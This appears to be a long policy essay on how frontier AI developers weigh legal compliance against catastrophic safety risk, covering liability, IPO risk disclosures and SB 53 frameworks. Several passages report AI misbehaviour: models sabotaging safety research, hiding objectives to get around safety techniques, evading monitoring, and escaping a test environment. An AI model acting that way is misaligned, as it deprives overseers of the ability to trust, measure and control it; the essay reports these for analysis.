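On these figures, the objection is right about Europe, where the legal exposure has the highest expected cost and belongs first in the matrix. That estimate is on the high side because it counts lost sales rather than lost profit. But the fuller account of legal exposure also moves the SB 53 entry above the catastrophe, which drops from second place to third even though its expected cost is ten times as high.

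A company could include the catastrophe in the compliance entry through COSO's health and safety category, whose top band includes multiple deaths. Curtis and Carey tell companies to set the impact score by the worst consequence, so the impact of the SB 53 breach would rise to 5. The company would then have to choose a likelihood. If it used the 5 per cent chance that a regulator finds the breach, the entry would score 10, but the finding would not cause the deaths that set the impact at 5. If it used the 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the entry would score 5 and no longer describe the legal risk.

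It is also unclear whose deaths would count. COSO's description of the category mentions employees, patients and customers. Curtis and Carey refer to "third parties", which could include strangers, though their examples are customers and vendors.

### Harm the company could not pay for

Civil liability ties the company's losses more closely to the hazard than a fixed fine does, because damages rise with the harm. But the company's losses stop rising once it runs out of money. Lawyers call a party that can't pay all it owes "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability as if it cost $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on making it safe.

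In Shavell's model, this reduces spending on safety. Let *x* be the cost of precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. But if the company's assets, *y*, are less than *L*, and it cares only about its average costs, it will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore spends too little on precautions, and if its assets are low enough, it takes none.

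Suppose the illustrative developer could raise $20 billion for the victims of a catastrophe. Its expected damages would be at most $20 million a year, and the other $80 million of expected harm would fall on the victims or on taxpayers. A fix that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the company only $10 million in damages, so the company would lose money if the fix cost $15 million.

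That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would accept the partial fix as proper care, the fix would remove the whole $20 million in expected damages, so the company would gain by spending $15 million on it. Shavell therefore finds that the problem is less severe under negligence but doesn't disappear.

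Insurance may not close the gap, because companies that can't pay in full have less reason to buy it. If this developer bought $100 billion of cover, four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that other people would otherwise bear.

A large fine can make up much of the difference, which is a good reason to take compliance risk seriously. The expected European fine and the expected damages total $95 million a year, close to the full $100 million of expected harm, so a complete fix costing $60 million a year would be worth buying. Under SB 53 alone it would not be, because the company would save only about $30 million, even counting the wider losses.

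Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could cover the damage from a sufficiently large catastrophe. For comparison, Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company can't, with the riskiest paying most, so that they have a reason to watch one another. A commentary from the research institute LawAI agrees that ordinary compensation can't deter harms too large to compensate, but argues that changes to liability law could solve the problem.

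Owners want their company to survive, which seriously weakens the case for expecting too little care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners of an insolvent company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If investors valued the illustrative company at $400 billion, mostly for its future profits, and a catastrophe would destroy it, the owners' expected loss would be $400 million a year, four times the expected harm. They might therefore want more spent on safety than society would.

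But the same model predicts that a company will spend even less on safety than its limited assets would suggest if it fears failing through low profits more than through liability. This may describe a developer that expects to go out of business if a rival releases a better AI model first. Owners may also count on a government rescue.

Managers would also have to take a 0.1 per cent chance seriously. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research suggesting that people, including managers, tend to neglect rare, very large losses and sometimes treat tiny probabilities as zero. Older firms in industries that have already had disasters tend to take such risks more seriously, but frontier AI is a young industry.

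These arguments affect how much the company would want to spend on the controls, but not the catastrophe's score. The catastrophe gets a 5 on the matrix whether the company's managers count $20 billion in damages, $100 billion in harm or $400 billion in lost value.

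## What AI companies tell investors about regulation

Two frontier developers sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026, and US law required both to describe their risks in a prospectus. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI may follow. Writing in *AI* in late October, Parekh (2026) expected its offering in 2027.

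These prospectuses show how each company describes regulation when it faces heavy liability for getting it wrong. They resemble risk registers in some ways, but they are written for investors.

### What a risk factor is for

A risk factor is a warning to people who might buy a company's shares. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires companies to describe the material factors that make an investment in them speculative or risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

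In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and magnitude, judged against the company's activity as a whole. A risk register combines the same two estimates. But shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so if a catastrophe bankrupts the company, they lose the same amount whether the damage comes to $50 billion or $50 trillion. The top severity band of a risk matrix has the same fault, because it gives the same score to all damage above its threshold.

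A risk factor also lacks most of a register's fields, including a score and an owner. It seldom describes the company's safeguards, partly because SEC staff often ask companies to remove reassuring language that weakens a warning. Investors therefore can't conclude that a company has no safeguards just because a risk factor doesn't mention any.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors who buy a security sue if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates a material fact or omits one that the law required. They don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters can be liable too, unless they show they took reasonable care to check the filing.

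Damages under Section 11 can't exceed the offering price of the shares, so the theoretical maximum for Anthropic's offering is $81.3 billion. A real award would be much smaller, because the company owes only for losses that the misstatement caused. Even so, a frontier developer that hides a hazard from investors could lose far more than the $1 million penalty for violating SB 53.

Annual reports expose a company to less liability than its first prospectus does. Investors who sue over an annual report generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that complete silence about a risk doesn't break the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A company therefore has more reason to mention a remote catastrophe in its first prospectus than in later annual reports.

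Companies tend to respond to these rules by warning about nearly everything. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30 per cent of its IPO filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). But Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, pointed out that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The length is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is unusually worried.

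A warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2018, Alphabet discovered a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+, and then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over those statements.

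For this reason, the most informative words in a risk factor are often "have" and "continue". Anthropic and SpaceX both use such words to admit that a risk has already occurred. Anthropic warns that regulators "have and could continue to use" its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny. SpaceX warns that it "could continue to be subjected to claims and investigations" over the output of its AI products.

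### Regulation in the two prospectuses

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces the prospectus's main passages on regulation. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers frontier AI laws and harmful AI output in two risk factors, which the SpaceX column below describes.

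| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation as a cost | Yes: heavier compliance burdens, later releases, slower growth | Yes: fines, delayed or halted deployment, lost features |
| Regulation as a response to danger | Yes, for the rules Anthropic advocates | Only as a reaction to public concern |
| Regulation as protection against less careful rivals | Partly: Anthropic wants industry-wide standards but fears that rivals will face lighter ones | No |
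| Harm done by models | Separate warnings about misaligned models and misuse | Harmful output that leads to claims and investigations |

SpaceX covers AI law in a risk factor whose heading lists fifteen subjects, including privacy, content and competition. AI is seventh. In one parenthetical, the company lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of new legal frameworks. It says such laws could raise costs for the company and its customers, delay or halt new systems, and force it to change or drop features.

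Neither factor mentions biological weapons, mass casualties or loss of control. An investor who read only this passage would not learn what harm the three laws are meant to prevent. A lawyer's list of duties can leave out the danger in the same way, and the omission doesn't show how SpaceX's staff handled the laws internally.

SpaceX gives much more space to Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes. It discloses investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people used its AI products to make explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. It also mentions an inquiry that Ireland's data protection regulator opened in February 2026, and says it has already lost access to some markets because of regulatory action. This emphasis makes sense in a document for investors, because the company already faces these lawsuits and had not yet reported any losses there from a frontier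 AI law.

SpaceX comes closest to treating regulation as a response to danger when it warns that governments might restrict or ban AI if people perceive it as "significantly disruptive to society". The warning is about public perception of AI and the harm regulation would do to the company. SpaceX also acknowledges that people might use its models for activities that threaten others' safety, but the consequences it lists are legal liability and damage to its brand.

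SpaceX does describe a physical hazard elsewhere in the same filing. In a separate risk factor, it warns that its reusable rockets will fly over populated land for extended periods, and that one could break up, go out of control or scatter debris. It acknowledges that its safeguards may not always protect the public. The section still ends with reputational harm and legal liability, as risk factors usually do, but readers can see how someone could be killed. Such a passage is probably easier to write because rockets have a long record of accidents and a regulator that investigates them. The Federal Aviation Administration had required mishap investigations into several Starship test flights, and the rocket could not fly again until the agency was satisfied about public safety.

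### Anthropic's warnings about danger and about rules

Anthropic describes the danger more directly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warns that increasingly autonomous models could take harmful actions on their own and at scale, and that criminals could use them to write malware or attack infrastructure. It also says misuse in biology could do even greater harm. These concerns overlap heavily with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but Anthropic presents them as risks of the technology itself, which would remain if California repealed the law.

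Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warns that misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend, could sabotage that work or plant weaknesses in later models. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. In a risk register, this would be a warning that a key risk indicator was becoming unreliable.

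Anthropic also gives investors an unusual warning that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer could cover, and perhaps more than the whole insurance industry could. In effect, the company is telling them that it could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awards against it.

According to the passages in Lansing, Anthropic advocates oversight of AI so that capabilities don't advance faster than the safety and security practices needed to support them. It also warns that such rules would apply to Anthropic and could increase its compliance burdens, affect when it releases models and slow its growth. SpaceX's risk factor on AI law warns about the effects of regulation on the company but doesn't give a reason to support it.

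That difference partly reflects the companies' politics. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and Lansing cites a Politico report that it has been quietly pitching lawmakers its own bill, which would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A company that campaigns for regulation has to tell investors why, since the campaign could reduce their profits. Anthropic also lists retaliation for its safety stance as a risk, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

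Anthropic says less about how regulation might protect it from careless rivals. Industry-wide standards would also bind its competitors, so a company that already spends heavily on safety could gain from them. But the passages on competition mostly describe how regulation could put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic fears being treated more strictly than "less transparent competitors" because regulators can read what it publishes. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports a further warning that tighter rules in the West could let companies in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster.

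If publishing test results and incidents attracts regulators, as these warnings suggest, a developer can reduce its compliance risk by publishing less, but outsiders would then know less about the safety risk. Laws that require every large developer to publish the same kinds of document weaken the incentive to publish less, which is one reason a relatively open company might want them.

Fines are too small to explain why either company worries about the state laws. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, in about eight minutes. The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of turnover, which would be about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Both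 companies emphasise delays and restrictions, which could cost them more than either fine.

### Annual reports

Publicly traded companies have to update their risk factors every year in a 10-K report. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies, covering five years. It combined keyword analysis with closer reading. The share of companies mentioning an AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to more than 43 per cent in 2024.

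Companies disclosed legal and competitive risks most often. They gave less attention, though a growing amount, to risks to society, which the researchers defined to include cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. Many disclosures were generic or contained little detail about how the company was responding.

The study is good evidence of how public companies in general write about AI, but weaker evidence about frontier developers, because most of the 7,000 companies use AI without training advanced models. A retailer with a chatbot, for example, has good reason to worry more about lawsuits than about biological weapons. The 2024 reports also came before SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law.

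Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are closer comparisons, since all three develop large models. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2018 that AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that damage its brands and reduce demand. Microsoft acknowledged in its report for the year to June 2024 that poor development or deployment of AI, by Microsoft or others, could harm individuals or society. It listed regulatory action and legal liability, including under new European law, among the possible results. Both companies present regulation as a cost to themselves, and harm to the public mainly as a cause of lost trust or lawsuits.

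Meta's report for 2023 listed AI risks including inaccuracy, misinformation, bias, toxicity, defamation, and sanctions and export controls. SpaceX's 2026 filing has much the same list in much the same order, with a few additions such as deepfakes, sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its user) and AI deception. Lawyers often reuse wording from earlier filings because it has already survived review by the SEC and opposing counsel, so shared wording may reflect this practice more than what managers at either company fear.

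Whether a risk is material also depends on the company's size. *Basic v. Levinson* measures a possible loss against the whole of a company's activity, and Alphabet's revenue was $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A billion-dollar loss from an AI incident would be serious for a small developer but might not be material for Alphabet. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore legally give investors quite different warnings.

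### Whether the filings neglect the public

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains that Anthropic's prospectus covers catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents only as possible harms to Anthropic. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, which records who was harmed by each. Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let a machine do their work.

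The description is accurate, but the law largely explains it. Item 105 requires companies to disclose what makes their shares risky, and the SEC's job is to protect investors. Measuring harm to everyone would require different evidence and a judgment about which harms to strangers matter most, which securities lawyers have no special skill at making. Some of Chakravorti's examples of missing harms, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content for OpenAI, also have little to do with Anthropic.

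Chakravorti accepts much of this. He credits Anthropic with doing the prospectus's traditional job "with unusual zeal" and proposes a second document, a Public Risk Statement, to cover harm to other people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must already balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct. Delaware law also requires it to report to shareholders on those interests at least every two years. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts but not their results.

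He also argues that the line between harm to investors and harm to the public is less clear than the law suggests, because investors may eventually pay for public harm. Victims can sue, and governments can impose new taxes or rules. If one company's model damaged the wider economy, an investor whose pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies would also lose money on the rest of the portfolio. The prospectus leaves this loss out because it describes the risk of buying one company's shares.

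### Whether Anthropic softened the danger

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, makes a different complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

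The sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" supports him. As Lansing reproduces it, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and by outside researchers and policymakers, about the risks from "sufficiently advanced AI systems" if developers fail to use appropriate safeguards. The sentence doesn't mention Claude or give a probability.

Anthropic's staff have been blunter elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that in September, after a researcher resigned and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives, a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would belong at the top of a company's risk register, whatever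 scale its managers used.

Legal caution may account for some of the wording. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the company doesn't sincerely hold it, or if leaving out facts about its basis makes it misleading. If Anthropic had given investors a probability of extinction, it might have had to defend the basis for the number in court. "Concerns have been raised" is safer than an estimate because it states a fact that is hard to dispute, but it is only a guess that the lawyers chose the passive voice for this reason.

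Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest for extinction and weaker for the harms that might come before it. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour by its own models could corrupt its safety research, and that its ability to detect such behaviour may be getting worse. A company that only wanted to look ordinary could have left that out, though Section 11 gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose what it knew.

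### What the filings reveal about priorities

A prospectus is good evidence of what a company knew. Most of a company's directors have to sign its registration statement, so Anthropic's board can't plausibly say later that nobody had told it about misaligned models. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, and a published warning makes it harder to argue that a risk was unforeseeable. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's own warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

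Anthropic's private risk register, if it keeps one, probably has entries for misaligned models and serious misuse, since the company describes these hazards to investors in such detail. The filing doesn't show how any such entries are scored, who owns them or whether they get more money than the entries for new laws.

The number of words about a risk is a poor substitute for a risk score, because lawyers write more when the risk is complicated, when a lawsuit is under way or when another company's filing offers a convenient template. The order of the risk factors isn't a reliable guide to their seriousness either, because Item 105 asks companies to organise them logically rather than rank them.

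A risk's absence from a filing is even harder to interpret. SpaceX doesn't discuss weapons or loss of control in its risk factors on AI law and harmful output, but one of the laws it names there, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing those risks. Someone at xAI has to work on them for the company to comply. The omission suggests that SpaceX's lawyers didn't think investors needed to hear about these risks in that context, but it doesn't show that xAI's engineers had ignored them.

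Comparing one company's filings over time may eventually be more useful than comparing different companies' filings. Both developers now have to file annual reports, in which a warning that problems "could" occur may become a statement that they "have" occurred, or may disappear. If Anthropic dropped its warning about measuring alignment, it might have solved the problem, or its lawyers might have removed the warning because annual reports carry lighter liability. Outsiders would need evidence from its safety tests to tell which.

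## Separate documents for legal compliance and for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two policies on catastrophic harm. One is a compliance framework, which explains how the company meets the frontier AI laws. The other is a safety framework, a voluntary policy the company first wrote before those laws existed. These pairs of policies are the nearest public equivalent to a risk register with separate entries for compliance risk and safety risk, although they don't show whether the companies' private registers also separate the two risks.

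Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and kept its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary framework. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement on 28 May. The table compares OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's compliance framework with the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

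| | OpenAI: compliance | OpenAI: safety | Anthropic: compliance | Anthropic: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain how OpenAI meets SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice | Set OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meet SB 53 and other legal requirements | Set out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be |
| Harm | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Follows the legal definitions | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
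| Kinds of risk | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | As OpenAI's compliance framework, plus sabotage by AI | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Models | Models the laws cover, once released, and some internal ones | Not tied to the laws' computing thresholds | Anthropic's frontier models | Public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks |
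| Thresholds | Three tiers for most risks | "High" and "Critical" | Tiers | Capability thresholds, each with planned and recommended safeguards |

### How the documents differ

The compliance frameworks cover smaller disasters than the safety frameworks do. If a model helped hackers do $20 billion of damage in one attack, the harm would be far above the threshold in OpenAI's compliance framework but well below the one in its safety framework. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms.

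The compliance documents also cover more kinds of harm. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, and neither safety framework has one for manipulation. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a web page that lists the company's promises, its compliance framework assesses both. A risk register based only on Anthropic's scaling policy would leave out hacking, and one based only on the compliance framework's list of risks could leave out automated research, which Anthropic fears could speed up every other danger.

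The dollar amounts in OpenAI's two definitions of harm differ by a factor of at least 100, but its capability thresholds for hacking and biological weapons are nearly the same in both frameworks. Tier 3 for hacking in the compliance framework is worded almost identically to the "Critical" level in the safety framework. Both describe a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model that crosses one threshold therefore crosses the other, regardless of which definition of harm OpenAI uses.

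The two frameworks differ mainly in what OpenAI promises to do once a model reaches a given risk tier. Under the safety framework, it must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the compliance framework, OpenAI promises to reduce risks to acceptable levels with measures it considers appropriate, and not to deploy a model whose risks remain above those levels. The compliance framework does not attach particular safeguards to any tier.

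OpenAI's compliance framework gives loss of control its own category because both SB 53 and the European Code cover it. Its safety framework instead splits the subject between self-improvement and several "research categories", such as a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track as closely. OpenAI thus seems to have added a hazard to its formal list because of the law. But it describes most of the new tiers as exploratory and may change them substantially.

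Different people are also responsible for each document. OpenAI's legal function oversees updates to the compliance framework and works with other teams to decide which updates are needed. The heads of the safety teams, the chief information security officer and the general counsel can all propose changes. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The legal function also considers what the yearly reassessment should take into account, such as new laws, new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

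It makes sense for lawyers to decide what belongs in a document meant to satisfy regulators. But researchers who discovered a hazard that no law mentions would have to persuade those lawyers to include it. A different body, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the safety framework. The group consists of leaders from across the company and recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

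At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework doesn't name an owner for the framework.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In late 2025, the other large developers each had one published framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's main safety policy is called the Frontier Governance Framework, which is also the name of OpenAI's compliance document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models,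 counts twelve companies with such policies.

The Future of Life Institute's list came out before SB 53 took effect, so it also gives only one framework each for OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes it weak evidence about whether the other four companies have since added a second document.

No law requires a company to keep two separate documents. A company could designate its existing safety policy as its SB 53 framework, and every promise in it would then become enforceable in California. A single document is simpler for outsiders, who have one set of promises to check, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to edit the safety policy.

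### Why a company might want two

The companies give practical reasons for keeping the documents separate. Anthropic wants its scaling policy to reflect what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. In the policy, it also says it wants to focus on the risks it considers most important rather than cover every legal obligation. OpenAI calls its safety framework "the foundation" and says its compliance framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

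The reasons for keeping separate documents are plausible. European regulators want companies to discuss manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can address better by monitoring models in use than by testing them before release. A company might reasonably leave that discussion out of the policy its researchers use to decide when a model is too dangerous.

Neither company mentions liability, but SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less only in the framework they publish under it. If a developer promised in that framework to have outsiders test every new model and then missed a test, it could face a fine and an investigation. If it made the same promise in a voluntary policy, it would mostly face embarrassment. A cautious lawyer would therefore write in the framework that the developer "may" use outside testers, and let the safety team make the firm promise in the voluntary policy.

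The wording partly fits this prediction. In its compliance framework, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic commits to a third-party review of its procedures about once a year, and to outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. But these are different companies, and Anthropic might have made the same promises in a binding document.

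Anthropic's scaling policy also contains some of the softest language in any of these documents. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" and says it can't commit to its recommendations for the whole industry unless others follow them too. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. So a voluntary policy doesn't always promise more than a binding one, and it can also let a company publish an ambition that it would never put in a document a state can enforce.

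Keeping separate documents affects how easily a company can change its safety commitments. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments, but that protection applies to the framework a company publishes under the law. Anthropic published its reasons when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, though California's rule about justifying material changes probably didn't require it to, since the company had already designated the other document for compliance.

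### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to measure how much the voluntary frameworks promise. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

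A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51 per cent. At least one competitor had already made each of those commitments, which suggests that much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved technical problems. The gap between the typical company and the best practice was widest in governance, which includes who decides, who checks and who tells the board.

No company scored as high as 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable test for them. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common in the passages on the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. The researchers conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as promises outsiders can enforce.

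The scores are based on a demanding standard for a young industry. But they cast some doubt on the idea that fear of SB 53 made the frameworks vague, because the companies wrote these versions before the law took effect. Some may have anticipated the law, but it is more likely that companies already preferred to keep their options open and the law gave them another reason to.

### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

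The first public dispute over a binding safety promise began within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI rated High for hacking under its safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required.

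The argument is about one row of a table in the safety framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment when OpenAI deploys a model with the relevant hacking ability internally on a large scale, with no further condition. The risk column more specifically describes a model that could get around OpenAI's own monitoring if its hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

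OpenAI applies the condition in the risk column to the safeguards as well, so on its reading a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them. The company told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy.

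The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, because an earlier and less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test and relies on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The safeguards column favours the Midas Project. Another table in the framework gives OpenAI some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as the response when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating. The disputed safeguard applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so a breach would depend on how its staff used the model, which outsiders can't easily see.

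California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December the state doesn't appear to have announced any finding on the release.

The legal question and the safety question could have different answers. OpenAI might have broken a promise without endangering anyone, if the model lacked autonomy. But if the tests missed its autonomy, OpenAI might have complied with the law, on its own reading, while running a model that could evade its monitoring. A court could settle what the sentence means without determining whether the model was autonomous. If a register recorded the matter only as a dispute over wording, rewriting the sentence would look like an adequate response.

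OpenAI published its separate compliance framework less than four months after the release, and the disputed sentence isn't in it. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 doesn't oblige it to follow the safety framework at all. European enforcement was due to begin in August, which is reason enough to have prepared a compliance document that spring, so the timing is only weak evidence that OpenAI wanted this protection.

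### The missing risk tiers

The new document soon led to another allegation. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the models it had released since May, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project argued that this broke the compliance framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

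OpenAI had published evaluations under its safety framework instead, and rated Astra Critical for hacking. Since that level is nearly identical to Tier 3, readers could work out the missing tier. They couldn't do the same for loss of control, which has no rating in the safety framework. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment, so the loss-of-control tier was probably the one outsiders most wanted to see.

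It is less clear whether the omission broke the law. In the compliance framework, OpenAI says it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, uses them to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and documents the results in a report on each model. It doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every category. The Midas Project can answer that OpenAI describes those reports as its SB 53 transparency reports, which the law requires it to publish. Even so, the qualifier "where appropriate and practicable" gives OpenAI a defence that an unqualified promise would not.

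This case shows that a compliance document can add to a safety policy, not just repeat it in weaker form. If OpenAI had assessed loss of control as the document describes and published the result, the public would have learned something that the safety framework alone doesn't provide.

### Liability for voluntary promises

If a company makes a promise publicly but leaves it out of its SB 53 framework, investors can still sue if the promise is misleading, and states can still act under consumer protection law. Pao, Brien and Quinn, partners at the law firm Cooley, warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that plaintiffs can compare every document a company files under the new laws with its other public statements.

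Their main example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it was legally required to tell regulators what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court compared the company's public account with the regulatory record and let key claims proceed. The court decided only that the investors had alleged enough to continue.

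The court also let investors sue over the description of the cars as having "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines that term, but not over "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. Pao and colleagues conclude that companies should prefer non-technical language in public and look out for words such as "all" and "every".

That is good legal advice, but it could make safety promises less useful. A researcher checking a framework wants defined terms and statements that could turn out to be false, and these expose a company to lawsuits. The lawyers also recommend that companies record the factual basis for each claim before making it and use terms consistently across documents, which would help both groups.

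By that standard, it is awkward for a company to use two definitions of "catastrophic risk." Anthropic says in a footnote to its scaling policy that it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in a separate document.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that voluntary promises can have legal consequences. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI made misleading statements, including assurances that its test environments were secure and its monitoring constant. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices, which could cost far more than an SB 53 fine. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

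### Sorting the incidents

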